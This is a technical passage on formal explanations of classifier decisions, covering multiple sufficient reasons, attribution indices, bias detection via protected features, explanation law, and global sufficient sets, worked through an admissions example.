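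For a decision tree, splitting columns into tests never lowers the number of reasons. Each reason made of columns corresponds to at least one reason made of tests on exactly those columns, and different sets of columns give different sets of tests. The recidivism data has 15 columns in the version that Yu and colleagues used, and Sperner's limit for 15 columns is 6,435 reasons made of columns. If Audemard and colleagues had the same columns, their median of 10,387 reasons must include many that differ only in where they cut a column.

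The extra reasons are still correct. The applicant can learn from "above 60 with work experience" that she had points to spare, which she can't learn from "her score". But somebody who wants to know how many different sets of facts could have decided her case should count columns.

Yu and colleagues did count columns, using boosted models with 25 trees of depth three per class. They explained every test case in eleven datasets with 6 to 15 columns. The average number of reasons per decision ranged from 1.40 to 33.33 across datasets. Since every decision has at least one reason, an average of 1.40 means at least 60% of the decisions in that dataset had exactly one. Recidivism was among the eleven datasets, so its average was at most 33.33. Both the models and the features differ from those behind the 10,387 figure, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to counting columns.

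Large numbers reappear with images, even when each pixel counts as one feature. Yu and colleagues reduced pictures to ten by ten pixels and listed every reason for 15 images per task:

| Task | Average number of reasons | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| telling 1s from 7s | 4,028 | 1.9 hours |
| finding pneumonia in X-rays | 8,803 | 2.4 hours |
| telling 1s from 3s | 15,782 | 4.0 hours |

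For the original 784-pixel images, the search was stopped after two hours and the incomplete lists were used. Neighboring pixels often carry similar information, so many can replace one another. On small tables, by contrast, predictions with only one minimal reason can be common.

All of these counts let the other features take any combination of values, including impossible ones. Excluding the impossible combinations can increase the number of minimal reasons. In Cooper and Amgoud's example with 21 features, the number rises from one to 184,757.

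Comparable counts for random forests and neural networks are scarce, partly because confirming even one reason can take a lot of computation. According to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021), identifying a sufficient reason for a forest is DP-complete. It requires two hard searches, one to prove that the set has no counterexample and one to find a counterexample for every set with one feature fewer. A forest can still have many reasons. For example, 21 trees that each test a different feature amount to a majority vote, and if all the trees agree, the decision has 352,716 smallest reasons.

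For other models, differences in length provide indirect evidence. In the experiment with 3s and 8s in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, the smallest reasons were shorter on average than the irreducible ones from an older method, so some images had at least two reasons. Boumazouza and colleagues compared two methods on a neural network for digits, and these also returned irreducible sets of different average sizes. If both methods explained the same images, some of those decisions had more than one minimal set, at least for small changes in pixel values.

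## What to report when there are several minimal sets

A program that finds many sufficient reasons for a decision doesn't settle which of them to show. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) still lists choosing the best explanation for the user as a challenge. In the admissions example, the hardest case is Rosa, whose four features are all negative. She has applied before, failed the exam, and has poor grades and no work experience. Any of five pairs of these facts guarantees her rejection: {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}. The college has four main options:

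| Type of report | What Rosa would receive | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen reason | "no work experience and poor grades" | the other four reasons |
| Complete reason | "no work experience and any other negative value, or poor grades and either a failed exam or an earlier application" | nothing |
| Lists of features | necessary: none; relevant: all four | which features are enough together |
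| Scores | W 3/5, G 3/5, F 2/5, E 2/5 | which features are enough together |

### Choosing one reason

Reporting a single reason keeps the explanation short, but someone has to choose which one to report. Choosing the smallest doesn't help here, because Rosa's five reasons are the same size. Biradar and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Audemard and colleagues to choose according to the explainer's preferences.

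The deletion algorithm tries to remove features one at a time, so we can apply a preference without extra computation by starting with the features we least want in the reason. If any sufficient reason omits the first feature on the list, the algorithm will return a reason without it. For Rosa, the order F, E, W, G gives {W, G}. If we instead give each feature a weight and look for the reason with the lowest total, we need a solver that can handle weights, and ties may remain. With a weight of 3 for F and 1 for each other feature, {W, E}, {W, G} and {E, G} all have a total weight of 2.

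Preferring features that the person can change seems natural, but it doesn't guarantee useful advice. Rosa can't undo her earlier application, which rules out {W, F} and {F, G} and leaves three pairs. If the college names her exam and grades, and she improves both, it will still reject her because {W, F} still holds (her probability of admission would be 0.1438). Improving her work experience and exam result would also fail (0.1218). Of the three, only improving her work experience and grades would get her in (0.9057). {W, G} is the only pair that is also a contrastive set, and every other irreducible contrastive set includes F. A college that wants its explanation to double as advice therefore has to check the contrastive sets too.

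Preferring the most familiar set can lead to a different choice. Most applicants would easily understand "you failed the exam and have poor grades", but this is one of the pairs that fail as advice. Whoever writes the explanation therefore has to decide its purpose before choosing a preference rule.

Whatever the rule, a reader learns little from a single reason about the features it omits. Biradar and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that accepts anyone over 20 who wants a loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with a bank balance above 50,000. A 30-year-old with a score of 750 and a balance of 60,000 who wants an education loan has three sufficient reasons for acceptance. If the lender mentions only age and purpose, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score played any part, although it was enough on its own.

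Audemard and colleagues suggest that one reason represents the rest well if it contains few features beyond the necessary ones and includes most of the relevant ones. Tom's reason {F, E, G} fully meets both conditions. Rosa's {W, G} contains no necessary feature and omits half of the relevant ones. In their decision trees for a dataset of farm advertisements, the median reason had 20 features and the median number of necessary features per decision was 16, so most features in a typical reason were necessary. But the median number of relevant features was 73, so a single reason would typically leave out most of them.

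### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason* for a decision as all of its sufficient reasons joined by "or". It can be written in several ways, but they are all logically equivalent, so every decision has exactly one complete reason. Rosa's is

$$\big[\lnot W \land (\lnot F \lor \lnot E \lor \lnot G)\big] \;\lor\; \big[\lnot G \land (\lnot F \lor \lnot E)\big],$$

where $\lnot W$ means that W is negative. Multiplying out the brackets gives back her five pairs.

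Darwiche and Hirth obtain this formula from a circuit in two steps. Suppose the circuit for rejections tests W first. An applicant with work experience fails if she has poor grades and a negative value for F or E. An applicant without it fails if any of the other three values is negative. The first step, *consensus*, adds a third branch for applicants who would fail with or without work experience, which are those with poor grades and a negative value for F or E. Without this branch, only the second would apply to Rosa, who has no work experience, and it would give {W, F}, {W, E} and {W, G} but miss the two pairs without W. The second step, *filtering*, removes everything that depends on values Rosa doesn't have, which leaves the formula above.

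The complete reason can stay short even when the list of sufficient reasons is long. For the scholarship with 847 billion sufficient reasons, the complete reason is the 25 copies of the admissions rule joined by "and". Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, extend the method to decision trees and graphs with more than two classes and with numerical features. Computing the formula takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

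A short formula can still be hard to read, especially if it has several layers of "and" and "or". For the handwritten digits with millions of reasons, Audemard and colleagues doubt that anyone could understand the complete reason.

Confidentiality may also be a problem. Rosa has every unfavorable value, so her complete reason is the college's entire rule for rejecting people, and anyone who read it could predict every decision the college makes. Ines's complete reason is likewise the whole rule for admission. Tom's is only "F and E and G", which reveals one of three routes.

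The complete reason also shows when two people got the same result for different reasons. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if someone gets the same decision as Tom but doesn't satisfy his complete reason, none of that person's sufficient reasons applies to Tom. For example, an applicant with only work experience and good grades gets in because of {W, G}, which doesn't apply to Tom because he has no work experience.

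### Lists of necessary and relevant features

A list of necessary features and a list of relevant features are easy to read even when there are millions of sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues show both lists as a picture for one handwritten digit with 19,115,685 sufficient reasons. A viewer can see at once where the six necessary pixels and the 94 relevant pixels are.

The lists are nearly useless for Rosa, because no feature is necessary and all four are relevant. Ines has the same two lists, although her reasons are quite different. The relevant features form a sufficient set, since they contain at least one whole sufficient reason. But Izza and colleagues point out that this set is usually much larger than a single reason, and in Rosa's case it is her entire form.

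### Scoring features by how often they appear

A score can separate features that the lists treat alike. The simplest score is the share of a person's sufficient reasons that contain the feature. Audemard and colleagues called it *explanatory importance* in 2021, and Yu and colleagues called it *formal feature attribution* (FFA) in 2023. If $M$ is the collection of a person's sufficient reasons and $M_i$ contains those that include feature $i$, then

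$$\text{FFA}_i = \frac{|M_i|}{|M|}.$$

W and G each occur in three of Rosa's five reasons, so each scores 3/5. F and E each occur in two and score 2/5. A feature scores 1 exactly when it is necessary and 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, so the scores also give the lists of necessary and irrelevant features. They depend only on Rosa's sufficient reasons, unlike global importance scores and SHAP.

Biradar and colleagues propose three related scores. Two come from measures of voting power, and the third comes from a measure of causal responsibility:

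$$\text{Holler–Packel}_i = |M_i|, \qquad \text{Deegan–Packel}_i = \sum_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}, \qquad \text{Responsibility}_i = \max_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

The Holler–Packel index counts the reasons that contain the feature. The Deegan–Packel index gives more weight to short reasons. The Responsibility index uses only the shortest reason that contains the feature, and an irrelevant feature scores 0.

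| Applicant | Score | W | F | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | FFA | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| | Holler–Packel | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| | Deegan–Packel | 3/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| | Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ines | FFA | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| | Holler–Packel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Deegan–Packel | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| | Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tom | FFA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
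| | Holler–Packel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Deegan–Packel | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| | Responsibility | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Responsibility index ranks all of Rosa's features equally, while FFA ranks W and G first. For Ines, FFA ranks all the features equally because each occurs in two of her three reasons, while the Responsibility index ranks W and G first because they form her shortest reason.

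None of these scores can show which features appear together in a reason. Ines's FFA scores would still all be 2/3 if her reasons were {W, F}, {W, E, G} and {F, E, G}, so she can't tell from them whether her work experience was enough with good grades or with being a first-time applicant.

### Axioms for the scores

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their three indices is the only one that satisfies its list of axioms. All three lists include *symmetry* (renaming the features doesn't change their scores) and *null feature* (irrelevant features score zero).

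The Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices also share an axiom called *minimal monotonicity*. If a feature keeps all its reasons, its score must not fall when it gains new ones and must not change when it gains none. The two indices differ only in what the scores must add up to. Deegan–Packel scores add up to the number of reasons, which is 5 for Rosa, while Holler–Packel scores add up to the number of features in all the reasons, counting repeats, which is 10.

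The axioms for the Responsibility index give higher scores to features that occur in short reasons. A feature that is a sufficient reason by itself, and occurs in no other, must score 1. Under another axiom, merging relevant features must never give a score higher than the sum of their separate scores. For example, if we treat Rosa's W and G as one feature, it is sufficient alone and scores 1, which equals that sum.

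These results help show what each index assumes, but they don't show which one to use. Two of the lists require the same totals that their own indices produce, so anyone who prefers another index can reject those totals.

Biradar and colleagues also prove that scores based only on sufficient reasons cannot always add up to 1 and also satisfy symmetry, null feature and minimal monotonicity. For example, suppose a classifier returns yes when A is positive and ignores B. For a person with both features positive, the only reason is {A}, so B must score 0 and A must score 1. Now suppose the classifier returns yes when either feature is positive. The same person's reasons are {A} and {B}, and by symmetry each feature scores 1/2. But A has the same reason as before, so by minimal monotonicity its score should still be 1.

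Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version of FFA, which divides the Deegan–Packel index by the number of reasons. Its scores do always add up to 1, so it must break one of the axioms, in this case minimal monotonicity. Ordinary FFA also breaks minimal monotonicity, since A's share falls from 1 to 1/2 in the example.

I would not count this against FFA when the aim is to compare people. On the Holler–Packel index, Rosa's lack of work experience scores 3 and Tom's exam pass scores 1. Yet Tom would have lost his place without the pass, while Rosa would have gained nothing from work experience alone. Their FFA scores are 3/5 and 1, which is the more sensible order. For a single person, dividing by the number of reasons doesn't affect the ranking of features.

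### Where the scores disagree

The indices can rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose a prize goes to anyone who has won a competition, and to anyone who has passed an exam and has at least one of three references. A student with all of these has four sufficient reasons, namely the competition alone and the exam with each reference:

| Score | Competition | Exam | Each reference |
|---|---|---|---|
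| FFA | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

FFA and Deegan–Packel rank the exam first because it occurs in many reasons, while Responsibility ranks the competition first because it was enough by itself. If the rules accepted any of ten references instead of three, the competition's FFA score would fall to 1/11, although winning it would still guarantee the prize.

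*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* calls FFA an "unbiased" measure of influence. FFA is unbiased in that it needs no sample and no assumption about the population. But weighting every reason equally is also a choice, and it favors features that occur in many similar reasons.

The choice of index may matter less on real data. Yu and colleagues found that FFA and its weighted version were almost identical in their experiments, apart from scale. They also compared FFA with SHAP on eleven tabular datasets, where average rank agreement ranged from −0.39 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. This shows that the two methods measure different things. The comparison takes FFA as the correct answer, so it can't show that FFA is better.

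In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) use the same share for δ-sufficient sets and call it *local explanatory importance*. It can be computed over all of a person's minimal δ-sufficient sets or only the smallest ones. The method also works for models that predict a number, where the prediction has to stay within a chosen distance of the original.

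They suggest a threshold of 0.9. If all sixteen profiles are equally common, that threshold gives Rosa the same five pairs and the same scores as before. At 0.85, either W or G alone is enough, since each preserves the rejection with probability 0.875. W and G then score 1/2 each, and F and E drop to 0.

Amoukou and Brunel interpret a score of 1 to mean that the feature is necessary to maintain the prediction. This can be wrong when the score counts only the smallest sets. Ines has only one smallest exact reason, {W, G}, so work experience (W) would score 1, but she would still get in without it.

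### Scores from an incomplete list

An exact share requires knowing how many reasons there are, which can be very hard to compute. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing FFA is #P-hard even when every contrastive set is already known and each contains only two features.

Computing the shares is at least as hard as counting the reasons, which is known to be #P-hard. To see why, suppose the college changes its rule to admit applicants who either meet the old rule and have a recommendation letter, or have all four of the original features. If Ines has a letter, each of her old reasons becomes a new reason with the letter added, and the four original features form one more. If she had $N$ reasons before, the letter occurs in $N$ of the $N+1$ new ones, so its share is $N/(N+1)$. A share of 3/4 therefore means that $N = 3$. The same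 construction works for any collection of contrastive pairs, so an efficient way to compute the shares would also be an efficient way to count the reasons.

Programs therefore often stop early and compute the shares from the reasons found so far, so the result depends on the order in which they find the reasons. If a program has found {W, G}, {W, F} and {W, E} for Rosa, W scores 1 and each of the others scores 1/3. W wrongly looks necessary, and G looks no more important than E. If the first three reasons are instead {W, G}, {F, G} and {W, E}, W and G score 2/3 and F and E score 1/3, which is much closer to the correct values.

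Collecting sufficient reasons as by-products of a search for contrastive sets gives a more varied sample, because each new reason must omit at least one feature of every earlier one. Yu, Farr and colleagues compared this method with a direct search for sufficient reasons on 75 images and texts. The direct search produced more reasons throughout, but its scores were less accurate at first because the reasons were too similar. Its scores became more accurate than the other method's after about 4% of the longest running time, and it took 54 minutes on average to find the exact scores, compared with over five hours. Their solution starts by searching for contrastive sets and then switches to the direct search, which took 58 minutes and gave good scores at both stages.

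Early estimates of FFA can be useful. In the first paper by Yu and colleagues, the estimates for 100-pixel pictures of 1s and 3s had an error, summed over all pixels, of 5.74 after ten seconds and 2.67 after twenty minutes. SHAP's scores differed from FFA by 10.07. It is not yet known whether the estimates always improve this quickly.

Amoukou and Brunel limit the search in another way, by considering only the ten features that their random forest uses most often. This leaves 1,024 subsets to check. In a simulation with 100 features, of which five mattered, the method found 99% of the relevant features, and 2% of the features it selected were irrelevant. But for a digit with 94 relevant pixels, a limit of ten would give at least 84 of them a score of zero.

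Even when the list of reasons is incomplete, a feature that occurs in any exact reason is relevant. But a score of 0 doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, and a score of 1 doesn't prove that it is necessary. Changing the feature alone and running the classifier again shows whether it is necessary.

### What a chosen reason can hide

An organization that may report any valid reason can choose one that omits an embarrassing feature. Suppose a new law forbids the college from holding an earlier application against anyone, which makes F a *protected feature*. Two of Rosa's reasons, {W, F} and {F, G}, show that the college holds earlier applications against people. If it sends her {W, G} instead, the letter is true and she has no cause for suspicion.

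Darwiche and Hirth's results on bias show how much this tactic can hide. They call a decision *biased* if changing only protected features could alter it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They prove two theorems:

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions contains a protected feature.

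Rosa's rejection is not biased, because {W, E}, {W, G} and {E, G} don't contain F, so she would have been rejected as a first-time applicant too. But {W, F} proves that the classifier is biased. Among applicants without work experience, there must be two who differ only in F and get different decisions. Tom is one of them, and the other has Tom's exam result and grades but has applied before.

The first theorem implies that choosing among exact reasons can hide a biased classifier but not a biased decision. Tom's only reason contains F, so the college can't explain his admission without mentioning it. The theorem's guarantee holds only when the reasons are exact and every combination of values is allowed, because constraints can let a harmless feature stand in for the protected one. The theorems also cover only features somebody has listed as protected, so a postcode that stands in for ethnicity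 would go unnoticed.

Testing one protected feature at a time can miss bias. In Darwiche and Hirth's example with Lisa, applicants with good grades are accepted if they also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades and failed the exam, but he is male and comes from a rich hometown. His minimal sufficient reasons are good grades with gender and good grades with hometown. Gender and hometown are both protected. Changing either one alone doesn't affect the decision, but changing both leads to a rejection, so the decision is biased. A simpler test is to check whether the unprotected features together are sufficient for the decision. If they are, the decision is unbiased.

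Scores can't replace this check. Lisa's hometown has the same FFA score as Bob's, 1/2, yet her admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result were enough on their own. A positive score for a protected feature does prove that the classifier is biased.

An incomplete list of reasons can also make an unbiased decision look biased. If every feature is positive in the three-feature switch from the case against SHAP, a program that takes the reasons directly from the rule as written may find only the reason that contains the switch and miss the one made up of the other two features. If the switch is a protected feature, the decision then looks biased, although changing the switch would not affect it. Darwiche and Hirth warn that the 2018 algorithm of Shih and colleagues can miss reasons in this way. The problem doesn't arise for monotone classifiers, such as the one in the admissions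 example.

Approximate methods give an organization even more freedom, because it can rerun the program if it dislikes the rule it gets. Amoukou and Brunel ran Anchors repeatedly on the same people in a dataset about reoffending, changing nothing between runs, and got an average of seven different rules per person.

Using all the reasons makes such evasion harder. Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on classifiers that Dylan Slack and colleagues had designed in 2020 to deceive LIME and SHAP. Such a classifier first judges whether an input looks like a real person. It decides by race if the input looks real, and by harmless features if it doesn't. LIME and SHAP rely on many artificial inputs, so they mostly see the harmless behavior. In one test with two harmless features, these results show how often race came first:

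| Classifier designed to deceive | Existing method | Holler–Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| SHAP | 41.6% | 86.7% | 94.6% |

The Responsibility index detected race more often, but it also ranked each harmless feature first, or tied for first, in about 60% of cases, compared with about 15% for Holler–Packel. These tests used every sufficient reason and required full access to the model, which an applicant or outside critic rarely has. The classifiers were also not designed to deceive the new indices.

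### Whether sufficient sets help people

A correct explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. In the 2018 paper that introduced anchors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked participants to predict a model's behavior on new inputs. Participants were more accurate and needed less effort with anchors than with linear explanations or no explanation. They could decline to answer when unsure, which suits anchors because each is a rule that clearly applies to some inputs and not to others.

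Later results were less encouraging. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors, on tables and text. They found clear evidence of better predictions in very few cases. LIME helped with tables, but they found no clear evidence that Anchors helped with either tables or text.

Predicting a model is also different from using it to make good decisions. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues studied this in 2021 with a system that gave advice on managing diabetes. Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system but not their decisions. The explanations also seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice.

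None of these experiments compared one sufficient reason with several reasons for the same decision, so they can't show whether one pair, all five or a chart of scores would serve Rosa best. An experiment could show each version to different people and ask which changes would get her admitted. People who saw only {E, G} might well think that passing the exam and improving her grades would be enough.

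### What the law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people to the specific, principal reasons a lender turned them down. Stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The commentary treats each reason as a single factor rather than a set of factors that are enough together. It allows lenders that use scoring systems to choose the reasons in more than one way, such as by listing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If the college were a lender and all profiles were equally common, Rosa's list would be poor grades, no work experience, an earlier application and a failed exam, in that order. The list would be accurate, but she couldn't tell from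 it that two of these facts were enough to reject her, or which two she would have to change.

The commentary restricts selective explanation by barring lenders from leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't address the case where several minimal sets are equally good. Rosa's list has room for all four of her relevant features. When a decision has 60 relevant features, the lender has to decide which ones count as principal.

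European law comes closer to requiring contrastive sets. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could meet this duty by explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For Rosa, that would mean telling her that work experience and good grades together would have got her in. The ruling doesn't specify how many such changes a company must disclose when there are several.

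## Minimal feature sets for the whole model

Rosa's five reasons, Tom's one and Ines's three each explain the decision about one applicant. The college might instead ask which columns it could remove from its form without changing anybody's decision. The columns that remain would be a *global sufficient set*, a set of features that is sufficient for every possible individual. The condition is the same as for one individual, except that $x$ now ranges over everyone:

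$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } z.$$

In other words, any two applicants who agree on the features in $S$ get the same decision. The set {W, G} fails this test because Tom (− + + +) and an applicant with the profile (− − + +) agree on W and G, but only Tom gets in.

### Why there is only one

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan and colleagues prove that every classifier has exactly one irreducible global sufficient set. The main step is to show that if $A$ and $B$ are global sufficient sets, so is their intersection.

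Take two people, $x$ and $y$, who agree on every feature that $A$ and $B$ share. We can turn $x$ into $y$ in two steps:

1. Keep $x$'s values for the features in $A$ and switch all the others to $y$'s values. The result is a hybrid who agrees with $x$ on $A$, so the hybrid gets the same decision as $x$.
2. Switch the features in $A$ to $y$'s values as well. The shared features already match, so this step only changes features outside $B$. The hybrid and $y$ therefore agree on $B$ and get the same decision.

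So $x$ and $y$ get the same decision, as required. A classifier therefore can't have two different irreducible sets, because their shared features would form a smaller global sufficient set inside each. The proof works for features with any number of values.

The same argument fails for a single individual. {W, G} and {F, E, G} are both sufficient for Ines, and they share only G. Suppose we try to turn her into an applicant with only good grades (− − − +). The first step keeps W and G and makes F and E negative, which gives + − − +, and the classifier still admits this applicant. The second step makes W negative and relies on {F, E, G} to keep the decision the same. But that set guarantees admission only when F and E are positive, and the first step made them negative. The classifier rejects − − − +. A global sufficient set avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for the hybrid's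 values as well as for Ines's.

For Ines, the deletion algorithm can reach three different reasons, depending on which of the 24 possible orders it follows. If each check covers every individual instead, all 24 orders lead to the same set, because the minimal set is then unique. That set is also the smallest.

### The features that matter to somebody

Bassan and colleagues also show that a feature belongs to the set exactly when changing that feature alone would flip at least one person's decision.

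A global sufficient set must include every feature that can flip somebody's decision when changed alone, because two people who differ only in that feature can get different decisions. Together, these features are also sufficient. If two people agree on all of them, we can turn one person into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time. None of these changes can flip a decision, so the two people get the same one.

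The minimal feature set for the whole admissions classifier contains all four features. Tom would lose his place if any one of F, E or G changed, and the applicant with only good grades would get in if they also had work experience. Each feature is therefore necessary for at least one applicant, even though none is necessary for Ines.

The drawback of uniqueness is that the set must include every column that decides any case, whether it decides one in a million or half of them. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues warn that the set may in practice contain every column, in which case the college learns only that no column is useless.

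The set gives a strong guarantee about any feature it leaves out. By Darwiche and Hirth's definition, a classifier is unbiased exactly when its minimal global sufficient set contains no protected feature. Testing protected features one at a time is also safe for the whole model, although it missed the bias in the case of Bob, the man from a rich hometown who failed the exam. Changing gender alone flips the decision for a man with Bob's record from a poorer town, so a test that covers everyone detects the bias.

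An example in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* conflicts with the paper's own theorem that the minimal global sufficient set is unique. A global sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive set of every individual. The paper supposes that a classifier's contrastive sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and gives {2, 4} as the smallest set that shares a feature with all three. But {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} are the same size and also share a feature with all three. No classifier can have exactly these contrastive sets anyway. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips one individual's decision, then changing one of them alone must flip some individual's, so {1} or {2} would also be a contrastive set.

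### When some combinations are impossible

The hybrid in the proof combines values from two people, so the proof requires every combination of values to be possible.

Suppose the college's form has a second exam column, E′, and we count only forms on which it matches E. Then {W, F, E, G} and {W, F, E′, G} are both global sufficient sets. Neither has a surplus feature, so the minimal set is no longer unique. The features they share, {W, F, G}, are not sufficient, because Tom and an applicant who differs from him only in failing the exam agree on all three but get different predictions. The proof fails here because it relies on a hybrid of their two forms, with a pass in E and a fail in E′. We have excluded such forms, so neither set's guarantee applies to the hybrid.

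The test that changes one feature at a time also fails. Neither exam column can change without the other, so the test finds only W, F and G. Each additional duplicated column doubles the number of minimal sets, so there would be sixteen if all four columns had a duplicate.

Milder constraints may leave the minimal set unchanged. If everyone with good grades has passed the exam, twelve profiles remain possible. For each of the four features, at least two of these profiles differ only in that feature and get different decisions, so the minimal set is still all four features.

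The problem is most extreme if we count only the people in a dataset. No two rows have the same applicant number, so a column of these numbers is then a global sufficient set by itself, even if the classifier ignores it.

### Allowing some exceptions

A threshold makes the sets smaller, as it does for one individual. *Unifying Formal Explanations* defines a global δ-sufficient set as one that satisfies

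$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\Pr_{z}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

To interpret $v(S)$, pick a person at random and then pick a second person at random from everyone who agrees with the first on $S$. The value is the probability that both get the same decision. If the classifier admits a share $p$ of a group whose members agree on $S$, this probability is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ within the group. For {W, G}, with all sixteen profiles equally common, there are four groups of equal size:

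| W and G | Share admitted | Probability of the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| + + | 1 | 1 |
| + − | 1/4 | 0.625 |
| − + | 1/4 | 0.625 |
| − − | 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.8125. Repeating the calculation for the other sets gives the minimal sets at each threshold:

| δ | Minimal global δ-sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| above 0.875 | {W, F, E, G} |
| above 0.8125, up to 0.875 | {W, F, G}, {W, E, G} |
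| above 0.75, up to 0.8125 | {W, G} |
| above 0.6875, up to 0.75 | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} |
| above 0.656, up to 0.6875 | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G}, {E, G} |

As δ rises from 0.8 to 1, the number of minimal sets goes from one to two and back to one. At 0.8, only {W, G} is minimal. At 0.85, {W, G} falls short, and {W, F, G} and {W, E, G} are both minimal, each with a value of 0.875. At 1, the college again needs all four features.

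Bassan and colleagues prove that below δ = 1 the number of minimal sets can be exponential. Their example is again a majority vote, with each voter equally likely to vote yes or no. The value of a set depends only on how many voters it contains, and each additional voter raises it. With three voters, a set of one has value 0.625 and a set of two has value 0.75, so at δ = 0.7 all three pairs are minimal. With 21 voters, at some δ, all 352,716 sets of eleven voters are minimal. At δ = 1 the only minimal set contains all the voters, because any voter could cast the deciding vote.

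A set with a high $v(S)$ can still explain some decisions poorly. {W, G} guarantees the decisions for Ines and Rosa, but it preserves Tom's with probability only 0.25, since most applicants with good grades and no work experience are rejected. Even the empty set has a value of 0.531, because two applicants picked at random get the same decision slightly more than half the time.

### Why adding a feature never hurts

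For one person, adding a true fact to a set can make it less sufficient, as W does to Tom's {F, G}. The average over everyone never falls in this way. Four profiles share Tom's values for F and G:

| Profile (W F E G) | Decision | Probability with F and G fixed | Probability with W fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | admit | 0.75 | 1 |
| + + − + | admit | 0.75 | 1 |
| − + + + (Tom) | admit | 0.75 | 0.5 |
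| − + − + | reject | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Tom's loss is real, but the other three gain more than he loses, and the average rises from 0.625 to 0.75. For two-valued features, Bassan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gain from adding a feature $t$:

$$v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_S}\big[\,2\,P_1 P_0\,(g_1 - g_0)^2\,\big].$$

Within each group that agrees on $S$, $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the shares of people with $t$ positive and $t$ negative, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the shares of each that the classifier admits. The gain is an average of squares multiplied by shares, so it can't be negative. This holds for any distribution, including one with correlated features, and the result also extends to features and outputs with more than two values.

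With monotonicity, the deletion algorithm again works for every threshold. At δ = 0.8, we can drop F, which leaves 0.875, and then E, which leaves 0.8125. Dropping either W or G next would leave 0.656, so the algorithm stops at {W, G}, and no proper subset of {W, G} can reach the threshold.

Implementations should follow the paper's proof rather than its pseudocode. The pseudocode stops as soon as any removal would break the threshold, even if another would not. At δ = 0.8 it would stop immediately and return all four features, because dropping W first would leave 0.75.

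If the features are independent, $v$ is also *supermodular*, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one inside it. The exam adds 0.031 to the empty set, 0.0625 to {W, G} and 0.125 to {W, F, G}. This makes sense because an exam pass helps only in combination with other features in the admissions classifier.

Correlation can reverse the pattern. In Bassan and colleagues' counterexample, the output equals the first of two features, and the second is correlated with the first. The model ignores the second feature, but knowing it still helps us predict the first. The second feature therefore adds 0.08 when we know nothing else, but adds nothing once we know the first.

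### Where the whole model is easier to explain

One might expect a set that works for everybody to be harder to find than a set for one person. For exact sets, this is true of linear models but false for trees and networks:

| Model | Smallest set for one individual | Smallest set for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | sorting | NP-complete search for counterexamples |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | one pass over the pairs of leaves |
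| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete search for counterexamples |

Uniqueness makes the smallest sufficient set easier to find for trees and networks. For one person's prediction, the difficulty is choosing among a huge number of candidate sets. The whole model has only one minimal set, so we can find it by testing each feature separately and keeping those that affect at least one person's prediction.

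In a tree, we compare each leaf that admits with each leaf that rejects. A set is globally sufficient if it always includes a feature on which the two paths disagree. The tree that tests W, G, F and E in that order has three leaves that admit and five that reject, so there are fifteen pairs. Four of them are enough to show that the set needs every feature:

| Path to admission | Path to rejection | Only disagreement |
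|---|---|---|
| W +, G + | W −, G +, F − | W |
| W +, G + | W +, G −, F − | G |
| W +, G −, F +, E + | W +, G −, F − | F |
| W +, G −, F +, E + | W +, G −, F +, E − | E |

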